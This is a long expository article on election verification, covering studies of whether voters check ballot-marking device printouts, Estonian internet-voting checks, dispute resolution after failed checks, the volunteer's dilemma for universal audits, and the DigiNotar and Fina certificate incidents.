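| Told at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked at the scanner whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List, and asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

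The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never saw it. A reminder on arrival came too early to help. Among people given either of the two reminders at the scanner, eight of 56 (14%) reported the change, about double the rate without them (six of 91), but chance could easily produce that difference. Telling people that the paper was the official record got nearly all of them to look, but only four of the 25 reported the change. A glance that satisfies a poll worker may not be enough to find one wrong name among 13.

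Lists had a much larger effect. Twenty-six people voted exactly as their list directed, and 73% of them reported the altered race. Only one of the eight who voted differently from their list noticed anything wrong. With a list, a voter can compare two pieces of paper instead of relying on memory.

It is unclear how well lists would work in an election. Bernhard and colleagues generated the list at random with candidates from both parties, so many participants were voting for people they didn't know or wouldn't have chosen. Participants may have checked the printout because they wanted to follow the instructions. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend lists only tentatively. A voter who writes her own list at home might compare it less carefully, and many voters wouldn't write one. Lists left lying around could also reveal how people voted.

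Encouragement also slows voters down. Participants who heard reminders, including those with lists, took an average of 83 seconds to submit their ballots after printing, compared with 50 seconds for those without encouragement. A busy polling place would need standing room for these voters.

### What people can do when they try

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), three psychologists at Rice University, thought that earlier researchers had confused not checking with checking badly. For *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, they ran a mock election with 108 people, who voted from a list they kept with them. The ballot had either five contests or 40, and the experimenters altered either one contest or 40% of them on the printout. Only 25 people looked at the printout, but 19 of them (76%) noticed at least one change. Kortum and colleagues concluded that voters can find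 errors if they look for them and that the main problem is motivation and education.

Half the participants saw written reminders on the screen and heard spoken ones before voting and after printing. Of these, 44% looked, compared with 2% of those who got no reminders. People with short ballots were also more likely to look than people with long ones (33% versus 14%).

The 76% is hard to reconcile with the Michigan experiment, in which only about a fifth of those who looked without encouragement identified the change. The Rice participants did better partly because they had lists to compare with their ballots. Some also had a much easier task than voters would if an attacker changed a single race, because the experimenters altered up to 16 of the 40 contests on the ballot and counted finding any one of them as success.

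The Rice group then tested the ability to detect changes alone. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), 64 people voted from a list after being told to find any difference between the printed ballot and their votes. Together they examined 1,440 contests and made four errors, missing three changes and raising one false alarm.

That gives the study's reported accuracy of 99.8%, but most of the contests were unaltered. If the participants were spread evenly over the different versions of the ballot, the experimenters altered 224 contests and the participants found 221 of them, or nearly 99%. They did about equally well whether the ballot was short or long and whether it contained one change or several. So people can check a long ballot almost perfectly when they have a list, enough time and a reason to expect errors.

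The Rice participants needed nearly four minutes to check 40 contests, or almost six seconds each. In Gatlinburg, 47% of the 87 voters didn't look at their printed ballots, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. Their ballots had 18 contests, which would have taken about 100 seconds at the Rice participants' pace, and almost nobody can compare that many in four seconds. The observers couldn't see what anyone had chosen, so they couldn't tell whether a voter was checking only the race she cared about.

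In a comment under Princeton CITP's account, Juan Gilbert, who works on a different ballot-marking system, blamed the layout of the printed card, which he found very hard to read. Another commenter had a stronger objection to a second part of the Tennessee study, in which researchers stood 150 feet from a polling place and asked people who had voted whether a blank ballot was the one they had just used. When it listed the wrong candidates for one office, 56% accepted it as theirs. The commenter pointed out that nobody knew how long ago these people had voted or how long they had looked at the ballot. The test mainly measured memory, so it is weak evidence of how well a voter can check a printout in her hand.

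Voters elsewhere have spent longer checking. *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review* (Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock election in Los Angeles County in September 2019, before a new voting system went into use. Observers from Rice saw 41 of 81 voters check their printed ballots, and these voters took about two minutes longer to vote than the others. About half the voters checked in both places, but those in Los Angeles seem to have done so much more thoroughly. Some of the difference may come from the ballot, which has space between the contests and prints the voter's choices in bold. People at a demonstration of a new machine may also be more curious about it.

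The same review covers older experiments in which software altered the on-screen summary instead of a printout. In one from 2007, 52% of people who were told how to vote noticed the changes, compared with 12% of those who chose for themselves. In another, from 2009, 69% noticed when a vote was missing but only 39% noticed when their vote had been switched to another candidate, so a cheater would be less likely to be caught switching votes than deleting them.

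Low verification rates for printed ballots, then, seem to come mostly from a lack of motive and prompting, though prompting has to get voters to compare carefully and not just glance. Cryptographic checks are harder to do. Quesenbery and colleagues cite a test of three ways of doing a Benaloh challenge, in which between 61% and 81% of participants succeeded, depending on the method. The rest wrongly believed they had verified their ballots. In a comparison of three end-to-end verifiable systems, participants failed to verify 53% of the time and failed even to cast a ballot 42% of the time. These people were trying to use the systems, so better motivation alone wouldn't have helped them. The Estonian check requires less of the voter, because the phone does the cryptography and displays a name to recognise.

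Quesenbery and colleagues found no later experiment that overturned these results. They say it is still unclear what motivates voters to verify, and that there has been little research on which features of a printed ballot help voters check it accurately. The main new evidence since the Michigan and Rice experiments is the rise in Estonia's verification rate, which shows that the rate can double in a real election. Other election authorities can't easily copy that rise without knowing why it happened.

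### The rate that belongs in the formula

The detection formula needs the share of altered ballots that lead to a report, which is the product of three rates:

p = share who look × share of those who notice × share of those who report.

In the Michigan experiment without encouragement, the chance that a voter would report an altered ballot was 36/91 × 7/36 × 6/7, or 6.6%, assuming that everyone who noticed the change had looked long enough for the observer to record it. At this rate, an attacker could alter 43 ballots and still have slightly more than a 5% chance that nobody would report any of them. Using the 40% of voters who looked at their ballots as the reporting rate would wrongly suggest that altering six ballots carries at least a 95% chance of detection. At 14%, the average reporting rate after a reminder at the scanner, the chance of detection reaches 95% with 20 altered ballots.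 At 86%, the rate for the best combination of list and reminder, it exceeds 95% with two.

The Estonian figures need a similar correction, but nobody has measured how many voters there would notice and report an altered vote. At the 2013 verification rate of 3.43%, switching 86 ballots carries a 95% chance of detection only if everyone who checks an altered vote notices and reports it. If three-quarters of them noticed the wrong name and half of those reported it, an attacker could switch about 230 ballots before the chance of detection reached 95%.

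One reason to expect under-reporting in Estonia is the electoral committee's advice to voters whose check fails. According to Heiberg and Willemson, the committee tells them to vote again, preferably with a different computer and phone, and to vote on paper and notify the committee only if the error persists. If a voter's computer was infected and she switches to a clean one, her second vote will probably pass the check, and she may never report the first failure.

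The server does record her second vote, however. In 2019 about 2.5% of those who verified their first vote voted again, as did 2.1% of those who had not verified. If malware had been altering many votes, the rate among those who verified should have been much higher, because voters who saw the wrong name would have voted again. An election authority that watched this rate could detect a widespread attack even if few of the victims contacted it. Poll workers can likewise count how many voters ask to replace a printed ballot.

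Even the low Michigan rate would produce many reports of a large fraud. If an attacker altered 1,000 ballots and voters behaved like the 91 who had no encouragement, about 66 voters would tell a poll worker that the machine had printed the wrong vote.

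## What happens after a verifier finds a fault

Those 66 voters would not yet have stopped the attacker. Each would show a poll worker a ballot marked for the wrong candidate, and the poll worker would normally void it and let the voter start again. Appel and colleagues know of no formal procedure for a voter whom the poll worker turns away, and they see no sensible way to ensure that anyone investigates the machine. So the 66 would correct their votes, but the other 934 altered ballots would count, and nobody would have evidence to show a court.

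The voter can't prove her complaint, because the ballot is secret and nobody else saw where she touched the screen. A typical ballot-marking device clears her choices from the screen before it ejects the paper. A manufacturer could design the device to keep them on display for comparison, but hacked software could change the display to match the paper. She could film herself voting, but that is illegal in most American jurisdictions and would also let her sell her vote. She also can't be sure that she didn't touch the wrong name.

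### Contestable and defensible systems

Election researchers have long wanted voting systems to be software independent, meaning that an undetected change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Appel and colleagues object that this definition does not specify who must detect the change. If detection by one voter in a booth is enough, some ballot-marking devices qualify as software independent. Appel and colleagues therefore define two stricter properties.

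A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault produces a wrong outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. Without that evidence, a fraudulent outcome can stand even though some voters saw the fraud. A system is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, whatever went wrong along the way. Otherwise, anyone can claim fraud after a sound election and officials can't refute them. A system is strongly defensible if officials can also correct a wrong outcome from the ballots and records they already have, without a new election.

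Hand-marked paper ballots can meet all these standards if officials guard the ballots and audit the count. Suppose hacked software shifts the names on the printed ballot, so that the scanner counts a mark beside candidate A as a vote for B. A person reading the ballot still sees the mark beside A's name. The audit then contradicts the machine count, and a full hand count in front of witnesses finds the real winner. The same procedure exposes a hacked scanner. Errors in adding up precinct totals are even easier to find, because most scanners print a tape of their results when the polls close, which poll workers typically sign and let the public read.

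A ballot-marking device may print the wrong votes on the paper ballot, in which case even a perfect hand count could confirm the wrong winner. Even if officials became convinced that the devices had altered votes, they could not work out from the ballots who had won.

Cryptography doesn't necessarily let a voter who finds a fault prove it to others. In the STAR-Vote design, a machine prints and encrypts the voter's choices, and the voter can test the encryption with a Benaloh challenge. If the machine encrypts something other than what it printed, the challenge produces evidence that anyone can check. If it prints the wrong choices and encrypts those correctly, the voter has no evidence to show anyone, so an attacker who understood the system would cheat this way. Appel and colleagues therefore class STAR-Vote as software independent but neither contestable nor defensible. They accept that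 Scantegrity, which Takoma Park, Maryland, used in 2009 and 2011, can be both, but only because its voters mark paper ballots by hand and officials can audit those ballots.

### How many complaints a fraud produces

If no single complaint proves anything, officials might still act on a large number of them. In their Michigan study, Bernhard and colleagues work out how many to expect. Suppose n people vote, the margin is a fraction m of the votes, and voters notice, report and correct a share d of the altered ballots. The attacker needs nm/2 alterations to survive. Only a share 1 − d survive, so she has to make nm/[2(1 − d)] of them, and the number of complaints is

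nmd / [2(1 − d)].

With a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place, five altered ballots have to survive in each.

| Share of altered ballots that voters correct | Ballots altered per polling place | Complaints per polling place |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (measured without encouragement) | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 14% (measured after a reminder at the scanner) | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |
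| 86% (measured with a list and a reminder) | 36 | 31 |

Twenty complaints in one polling place would probably alarm somebody, but an average of 1.25 per polling place would not. At the rate measured without encouragement, there would be about one complaint for every three polling places. If complaints arrived at random, seven in ten polling places would receive none.

In an election with a million voters, those scattered complaints would add up to about 350. The detection formula would put the chance of detection at practically 100%, because it counts a single report as detection. Officials can't treat one report that way, since a few voters complain in every election. They have to decide whether 350 complaints are more than usual, which they can do only if someone is counting complaints across all thousand polling places.

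The number of complaints also rises faster than the correction rate, because every corrected ballot forces the attacker to alter another. Raising the rate from 7% to 14% adds less than half a complaint per polling place, while raising it from 80% to 86% adds about ten.

### Honest mistakes and false complaints

Some of the people who complain will have touched the wrong name or changed their minds, and some may be lying. The more drastic the response, the more complaints officials will want before they act. Bernhard and colleagues suggest, as illustrations, that officials might rerun an election if 1% of voters complained and start an investigation at 0.1%. With a 1% margin, complaints about a fraud just large enough to change the result would reach the 1% threshold only if voters corrected 67% of the altered ballots, and the 0.1% threshold only if they corrected 17%. With a 0.5% margin,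 the required rates are 80% and 29%. Voters without encouragement corrected 6.6%, too few to reach either threshold at either margin.

The threshold would be much easier to reach if few people used the devices. In Maryland, most voters mark paper by hand and only 1.8% use a ballot-marking device. To overturn a 0.5% margin there, an attacker would have to leave about 14% of the device users' ballots wrong. Even at a correction rate of 6.7%, one in a hundred device users would then complain. If the device users make up less than half the margin, even misprinting all their ballots cannot change the result.

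If officials instead lowered the threshold for annulling an election, a few liars could annul one. Appel and colleagues imagine a machine that alters 5% of ballots. If a tenth of voters check carefully and half of those notice a change, one voter in 400 asks for a new ballot. But if officials annulled every election in which one voter in 400 complained, 25 liars could annul an election with 10,000 voters. Appel and colleagues think no responsible authority would adopt such a rule. An investigation wouldn't solve the problem either, because a forensic examination may show that someone hacked a machine but can't prove that nobody did.

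Officials can also look for a rise in spoiled ballots, which voters hand back in exchange for a fresh one. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that this would work in large elections. His example is Harris County, Texas, where 1.2 million people voted in 2018. He assumes that 1% of ballots are normally spoiled and that only 10% of voters notice an altered ballot. Malware that moved the margin by more than 0.3 percentage points would then push the number of spoiled ballots above its normal range. In a local election with 9,000 voters, malware could move the margin by about 3.6 points before that happened.

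Wallach's limits are too optimistic, because an attack exactly at the limit raises the expected number of spoiled ballots only to the alarm level, and so sets off the alarm about half the time. Stark and Xie (2022), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, calculate how many voters an election needs to keep false alarms and missed frauds to 5% each. If the margin is 1%, voters normally spoil 0.5% of ballots, and 7% notice an alteration, it needs about 451,000 voters. In an election of that size, honest voters would spoil about 2,257 ballots, chance would often move that number by about 50, and the fraud would add only 158. If 25% of voters noticed alterations, about 37,000 voters would be enough. In 2020, the median turnout in the American jurisdictions Stark and Xie had data for was 4,470.

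These calculations assume that officials know the normal rate exactly, but it changes with the ballot's length, its layout and the voting rules. Wallach concedes that nobody will know the rate until many more places use the devices.

The alarm is also easy to set off on purpose. In the example with 451,000 voters, 158 people who handed back good ballots would trigger it as reliably as the fraud. They wouldn't have to lie or break the law. Stark and Xie point out that a campaign wanting to discredit the election could encourage its supporters to spoil ballots.

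### Tests that give officials their own evidence

Wallach also wants officials to test the devices during voting. Auditors would go to a machine that voters are using, enter votes from a script, compare the printout with the script, and keep the printout out of the ballot box. The test votes aren't secret, so observers can watch the auditors enter them. If the machine prints the wrong name, everyone present has seen it change a vote, and Wallach thinks a single case is enough to call the police.

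When a polling place reports unusually many spoiled ballots, officials can send more auditors there without having to decide which voters are telling the truth. Responding to a false complaint takes only some staff time, so officials can handle a few of them. The auditors may need to run many tests. A machine that alters one ballot in 20 at random will pass any single test 95% of the time, so it takes 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

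Wallach estimates that 52 teams of two could carry out about 500 tests in Harris County, or nine or ten per team over the whole voting period. If the machines altered 1% of all ballots, the teams would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. But a small local race is much harder to protect. If malware altered 400 ballots in one city in the county, 300 tests spread across the whole county would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Wallach therefore wants to send extra auditors where the stakes are high or there are many complaints.

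An attacker can also avoid the auditors by altering only ballots that the auditors are unlikely to imitate, such as those cast with the audio interface or large type. Wallach thinks officials could model voters' habits well enough to write realistic scripts. Stark and Xie answer that an accurate model would require observing more voters than most jurisdictions have, and that this would violate voters' privacy.

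Tests of this kind might make the devices contestable. Appel and colleagues say the devices would still not be defensible, because officials could convince the public that the tests were thorough only by publishing details that would help an attacker evade them. A failed test would also show that a machine cheated without showing who won, so officials would have to hold the election again. Wallach compares this to a flood that destroys a warehouse of ballots. After Hurricane Sandy struck just before the 2012 presidential election, American election officials began pressing states to adopt emergency procedures, and Wallach thinks similar procedures should cover cyberattacks.

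### The argument over VoteSecure

Internet voting has no paper record to fall back on and no polling place where auditors can test voters' phones. The question of what to do about a failed check came up publicly after the company Free & Fair released VoteSecure in November 2025. The Mobile Voting Foundation, run by campaigner Bradley Tusk, had paid for VoteSecure and announced that secure and verifiable mobile voting was within reach.

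Appel's response, *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (Princeton CITP, 2025), asks what an election official should do if many voters report that their checks failed. If officials cancelled the election in response, any organised group could force a cancellation by making false reports. Appel found that VoteSecure's threat model, in which the developers list possible attacks, discusses this case and marks it "Out of Scope".

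Tusk replied in a radio interview that every jurisdiction has its own view of how to handle disputes, so a vendor could build in whichever method it preferred. Appel answered, "There's nothing to choose from." He contrasted voting with banking, where banks can trace a disputed payment, many ask the customer to confirm it, and the law sets out how to resolve the dispute. The secret ballot rules out tracing a vote this way.

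In a statement published by Princeton CITP in January 2026, 21 computer scientists, including Appel, extended the criticism to every known form of end-to-end verifiable internet voting. They argue that only a tiny fraction of voters will run a separate checking app, and that if some of those voters do catch the system cheating, officials can't cancel an election over a few voters' unproven claims. The signers conclude that verification adds no useful security.

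Low participation is a weak objection on its own. Between 4% and 10% of Estonia's online voters check their votes, and in a national election that is enough for a large fraud to produce many reports. Low participation matters mainly because the reports prove nothing, and a small number of such reports is easy to dismiss. The lack of proof is a strong objection, but it applies to voters' checks of their own choices. It doesn't affect the proof that the published totals match the published ballots, which anyone can confirm without taking a voter's word.

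The statement quotes an earlier reply in which VoteSecure's developers said they disagreed with their critics about "what is achievable" when people vote unsupervised. The signers took this as an admission that the criticisms were accurate. *Computer Security Experts Clap Back at Mobile Voting’s Bradley Tusk* (2026), from the campaign group Free Speech For People, repeats that reading and says the developers conceded that specific weaknesses were unresolved.

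Kiniry and Zimmerman claim less for VoteSecure than Tusk did. They compare it to an engine and say that a vendor still has to build the car. A voter whose check fails should not cast that ballot, and should try again or report the problem. They acknowledge that the checks are voluntary and protect the election only if voters carry them out. They leave it to whoever builds the complete system to decide, among other things, how to investigate failed checks and what remedies to offer. They add that they have fixed three problems found by independent researchers, and that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election.

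This is a reasonable division of labour for most of a voting system, but it doesn't answer Appel's objection. A vendor that adds a complaints office and a set of rules still has no evidence of what the voter chose if the protocol doesn't produce any. Kiniry and Zimmerman say that VoteSecure is designed to provide software independence when it is properly built into a system and properly checked, but Appel and colleagues had already rejected that property as too weak.

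Other defenders of internet voting replied in the comments under Princeton CITP's statement. Manabu Muta, of the Japan & Estonia EU Association for Digital Society, proposed letting people vote again online or override their online vote on paper, with a public log that outsiders can audit in a dispute. Voting again lets someone who notices a wrong vote correct it without having to convince anyone. It doesn't help voters who didn't check, and the log can show which ballots arrived but not how the voters meant to vote. A developer of another system, DAVINCI, accepted that cryptography can't fully repair an infected phone. He suggested using specially secured voting software and starting with lower-stakes elections.

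### Evidence that a voter can show to others

A voter can prove some faults without revealing her vote. Suppose the authority digitally signs each receipt, which carries a confirmation code for an encrypted ballot. If the code is missing from the bulletin board, she can publish the receipt. Anyone can check the signature and look for the code, so the authority can't dismiss her as a liar. The signature also prevents voters from inventing receipts to make false accusations. This works only if nobody has stolen the signing key and the voter, or someone helping her, confirms that the signature is valid before she leaves the polling place, since a receipt with an invalid signature proves nothing later.

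A dishonest authority could accept a voter's ballot and refuse to give her a receipt. At a polling place, witnesses could see that the machine took the ballot and printed nothing. If she voted from home, she would have only her word that she had sent anything. Cryptographers who formally study disputes therefore ask whether an honest voter is certain to have her evidence when the election ends, even if the authority lies. They have proved that a protocol can resolve disputes and still be verifiable and receipt-free, but only under assumptions about which communication channels the voter and the authority can rely on.

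People who don't vote need protection too, because the authority might cast ballots in their names, and they have no receipt to prove they didn't vote. One solution is to require each voter to sign her ballot digitally, so that the authority has to produce her signature if she says she never voted. The public then has to trust whatever makes the signatures. In the comments on the January statement, one of its signers says that Estonia's system depends on its national identity cards and on the card issuers not having built in a back door.

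Testers can also produce evidence from unused ballots. In Prêt à Voter, the design on which Victoria's vVote was based, a tester can have a blank form opened and show everyone that the printed order of candidates doesn't match the encrypted one. The form has to be hard to forge, or a troublemaker could print a bad one. Appel and colleagues think this design could be made contestable, though with difficulty, because voters have to take part in an unintuitive check. They doubt it is defensible, since no recount could recover votes cast on misprinted forms.

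The table sorts the faults by what a verifier can show to other people.

| Fault | What the verifier can show | What others have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The totals don't follow from the posted ballots | The published record | That they all see the same record |
| A ballot is missing from the board | A signed receipt | That nobody stole the signing key |
| A challenged ballot doesn't encrypt the choices listed on it | The receipt and the opened ballot | That the receipt is genuine |
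| An unused form is misprinted | The form | That nobody forged it |
| The scanner misread a hand-marked ballot | The paper | That officials kept the ballots safe |
| A machine failed an official test | The printout, and witnesses to the test | That the witnesses saw every entry |
| A voter's printout or checking app shows the wrong name | Only her word | That she is neither mistaken nor lying |

All but the last give other people something to examine. An attacker's best option is therefore to change the voter's choice before the machine prints or encrypts it, because the altered vote then passes every later check. For that attack, the detection formula gives the chance that somebody complains. Whether officials can prove anything depends on what they do next, and in an internet election they can't send an auditor to test the voter's phone.

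## Checks that one person can run for everyone

A verifier who finds a false tally proof can publish the point at which it fails, and anyone who doubts her can repeat the calculation on the same data, whereas a voter who complains about her printout is asking officials to take her word for it. Dishonest verifiers therefore do little harm. Even if a hundred of them declare a false tally correct, one honest verifier can still show the error. If one of them denounces a correct tally, the next person to run the check will find that the proof holds.

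One verifier is therefore enough, provided she meets four conditions. She must be honest. Her software must correctly test everything the proof should establish. She must have the complete data, and it must be the same data everyone else has. She must also be able to tell the public what she finds without the prover blocking her. Several people who each meet only some of these conditions can't replace her.

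If each of n people has an independent chance q of being such a verifier, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When q is 1%, it takes about 300 people to reach 95%. The formula has the same form as the one for altered ballots, but n now counts possible verifiers. The size of the fraud doesn't matter, because a tally that is wrong by one vote fails the check just as a tally wrong by a million does. The assumption that q stays the same as n grows is weak, because people who know that others could check may leave the work to them.

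### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) gives the standard model of this problem. Each of n people decides whether to volunteer, at a cost c, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c, and additional volunteers do not increase that benefit.

Suppose everyone reasons alike and volunteers with the same probability. In equilibrium, acting and waiting must be equally attractive. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b unless the other n − 1 people all wait too, so the two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is c/b. Each person therefore waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

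(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If checking costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, the results are as follows.

| People who could check | Chance that a given person does | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The chance that nobody checks rises with the size of the group but never exceeds c/b, here 10%. Recruiting more possible verifiers therefore raises the risk slightly, while making the check easier lowers it a good deal. If free software cuts the burden of checking to a hundredth of the benefit, the risk stays below 1% for a group of any size.

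Verification poses a harder problem than Diekmann's game because a check is only useful if something is wrong. If everyone puts the chance of a fault at 5%, the expected benefit of a check falls from b to b/20, so nobody runs a check that costs b/10. A long series of clean elections could convince people that faults are this unlikely, and a cheater would then be less likely to be caught.

The model also leaves out several things that can make a check more likely. Everyone in it is alike, but a losing candidate has far more to gain than an ordinary voter from exposing a false tally. An authority can pay an auditor, or assign the check to one person, who then can't assume that somebody else will do it. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), each extra volunteer makes the job much easier for the rest, and a larger group can then be more likely to act if the job is easy enough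 to begin with. People may also be able to see whether anyone has acted yet. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that each person then chooses how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first. Election results become final within days or weeks, so a long wait is nearly as bad as no check.

Some people also want to be the one who does the job. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment with groups of two to eight people. The experimenters gave $10 to all but one member of each group, then asked for a volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help the person left out. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters told the whole room who had paid.

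If 15% of possible verifiers are this eager, a group of ten has a 20% chance of containing none, and a group of 30 has less than a 1% chance. A larger group is then safer, the reverse of Diekmann's result. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people can overcome the free-rider problem unless a task needs wide participation. Their conclusion fits a universal check, which needs only one person, much better than voters' checks of their own ballots. But writing verification software can take days and a good deal of skill, while giving up $4 takes half a minute and no skill. When helping cost $4 and was anonymous, about 40% of participants refused even if nobody else could help, so leaving a job to one person doesn't guarantee that she will do it.

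### A forged certificate and twelve mistaken ones

The web has a similar problem. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. The browser accepts the certificate if it trusts the authority, so anyone who obtains a false certificate from a trusted authority can impersonate the site.

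In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, found that an attacker had used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

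DigiNotar's staff had discovered false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the office records. They revoked the ones they knew of and brought in a security firm, which reported on 27 July that the intruder had reached a server that issued certificates. On 28 July DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had tried to validate a false certificate. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company kept all this secret. At least two competent groups had therefore found the fault by the end of July, and neither told the public.

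The secret came out on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had warned him about a certificate. Chrome applied an extra check to certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected one that passed the ordinary checks. According to SC Media's *Iran may be behind yet another SSL certificate spoof*, the user, "Alibo", linked to the text of the certificate. Others could then examine DigiNotar's signature themselves instead of trusting an anonymous stranger. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day and was bankrupt within a month.

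Alibo was probably not the first to see the warning. In the comments under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), an Iranian reader wrote that the same thing had happened to many of his friends in recent days. Another reader had been getting alerts about changed Google certificates for weeks and had attributed them to the way Google spread traffic over its servers. One public report was enough to end the attack, but it came too late for most of the victims.

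The DigiNotar affair led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, without waiting for a user to notice one.

The logs worked less well for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission, and all twelve were in the public logs. Fina revoked five within about half an hour, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Nobody reported the problem publicly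 until 1 September 2025, when someone posted about a certificate on the forum Hacker News, more than 18 months after Fina had issued the first.

Cloudflare had good reason to look for such certificates, since it operates logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates they didn't request. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company writes, "We failed three times." Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had no adequate way to filter the many alerts about its own legitimate certificates. Because there were so many, it also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. Even after the Hacker News post, staff misfiled two private reports from outsiders. They noticed a third, on a public mailing list, and declared an incident 69 minutes later.

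Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and destroyed the keys. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's software didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's did. Perhaps nobody complained partly because the mistake was harmless. An attack on thousands of users would have given many more people a reason to look, as one did in 2011.

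Still, the free-rider problem explains only part of the delay. Outsiders could see the certificates, and the fictional company name "TEST D.D." on them looked suspicious, but only Cloudflare could be sure that it hadn't authorised them. Cloudflare was slow because it had too many alerts to read, not because it was waiting for others to act. The complete-data condition also nearly failed. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require a certificate to be in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one".

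### The auditor and the observer in Estonia

Estonia pays a contracted data auditor to run the universal check. After an election, officials shuffle the encrypted online votes, decrypt them and produce a proof that they did both correctly. The auditor, which in 2023 was the accounting firm KPMG, checks that proof. Others may check it too. After the March 2023 parliamentary election, ERR News' *Online voting* quoted Arne Koitmäe, the head of the State Electoral Office, as saying that "anyone at all can actually write their own audit application".

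The Conservative People's Party (EKRE) blamed its poor result on online voting, so it had a strong motive to verify the vote. Court papers in a case before the Supreme Court of Estonia show that it wanted its own auditors to do this. The Electoral Office explained the system's architecture at a meeting, sent a general diagram, and added that the official auditor used its own audit application and operating system.

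The proof covers only the votes that reach the shuffle. Before that, officials remove repeat votes and the online votes of people who later voted on paper. *What's (still) wrong with Estonian e-voting?* (2023), by the election observer Märt Põder, points out that the official handbook didn't have the data auditor specifically check these removals. A voter can't check them either, since she can look up her vote for only 30 minutes after casting it. A student thesis, *Improving the Verifiability and Transparency of Estonian Internet Voting*, found no simple way to tell whether dishonest officials had swapped votes at this stage. It proposed a rule that every vote in the original ballot box must appear among either the cancelled votes or those that go on to the count. The electoral committee approved the idea for the 2024 audit application.

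In *Beyond the Happy Path* (2025), Tarvo Treier, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, then used fault seeding to study how many faults the audit of this stage would catch. In fault seeding, the tester plants errors on purpose and counts how many the audit finds. According to *E-hääletamise auditeerimissüsteemi puudujäägid* (2025), a formal question to the prime minister, the audit tool missed a considerable share of the planted errors. These included added "ghost votes" and online votes that still counted after the voter had voted on paper. An honest auditor relying on such a tool could approve a result that included votes nobody had cast. The same month, Tambur reported in *E-hääletuse usaldusväärsus suureneb* (2025) that the audit was becoming evidence-based.

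Põder is a good example of a volunteer. He has criticised the system for about a decade, and in the first two days of voting in 2023 he wrote a verification tool in about 250 lines of Python. It performs an individual check, as the official phone app does, but also saves the signed file containing the encrypted vote. He later wrote a program for casting votes. Few people can do this. Farzaliyev, Krips and Willemson had earlier built a small device for casting votes, described in *Developing a Personal Voting Machine for the Estonian Internet Voting System*. They expected few people to assemble one but thought those few could do much for public confidence. Põder says that in 2021 even the creator of the voting protocol failed to cast a correct vote with such a device.

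In *Votes without ballots* (2023), Põder reports two defects in the files he downloaded. The field that should have identified the electoral district contained "0000", and the digital signature was invalid. Because the official application produced every vote in the same way, he concluded that all 312,181 online votes broke the legal requirements and that officials should have rejected them. The summary of his talk in Chaos Computer Club's *Should e-voting experience of Estonia be copied?* qualifies this slightly to "arguably all". One person's check thus produced a finding about the whole election, because a fault in the official software shows up in any vote the software makes.

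The defects concern the form of the votes. They don't show that anyone changed a vote or that the totals were wrong, and OSCE's *Estonia 2023 parliamentary elections* describes internet voting as efficiently run, with minor technical difficulties. But the defects suggest that official checks had missed something basic. Põder says the Supreme Court assumed that the district field held correct codes when it ruled on three votes that officials had removed because of a wrong candidate list.

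He got no ruling on his findings because he missed the three-day deadline that Estonian law sets for complaints, and the Supreme Court declined to extend it. He says he missed it because officials delayed and then refused to give him the information he needed. Chief Justice Villu Kõve later told parliament that "electronic election cannot be based on faith alone" and that the electoral authorities should answer such technical claims with arguments.

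In June 2025 the Electoral Office published a statement about what the 2023 audit had checked. Põder considered it false and asked the National Electoral Committee to have it corrected. The committee replied that it had no power to do so. The Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) disagreed but still rejected his complaint, because a person can go to court over an election only to protect his own rights, not in the public interest.

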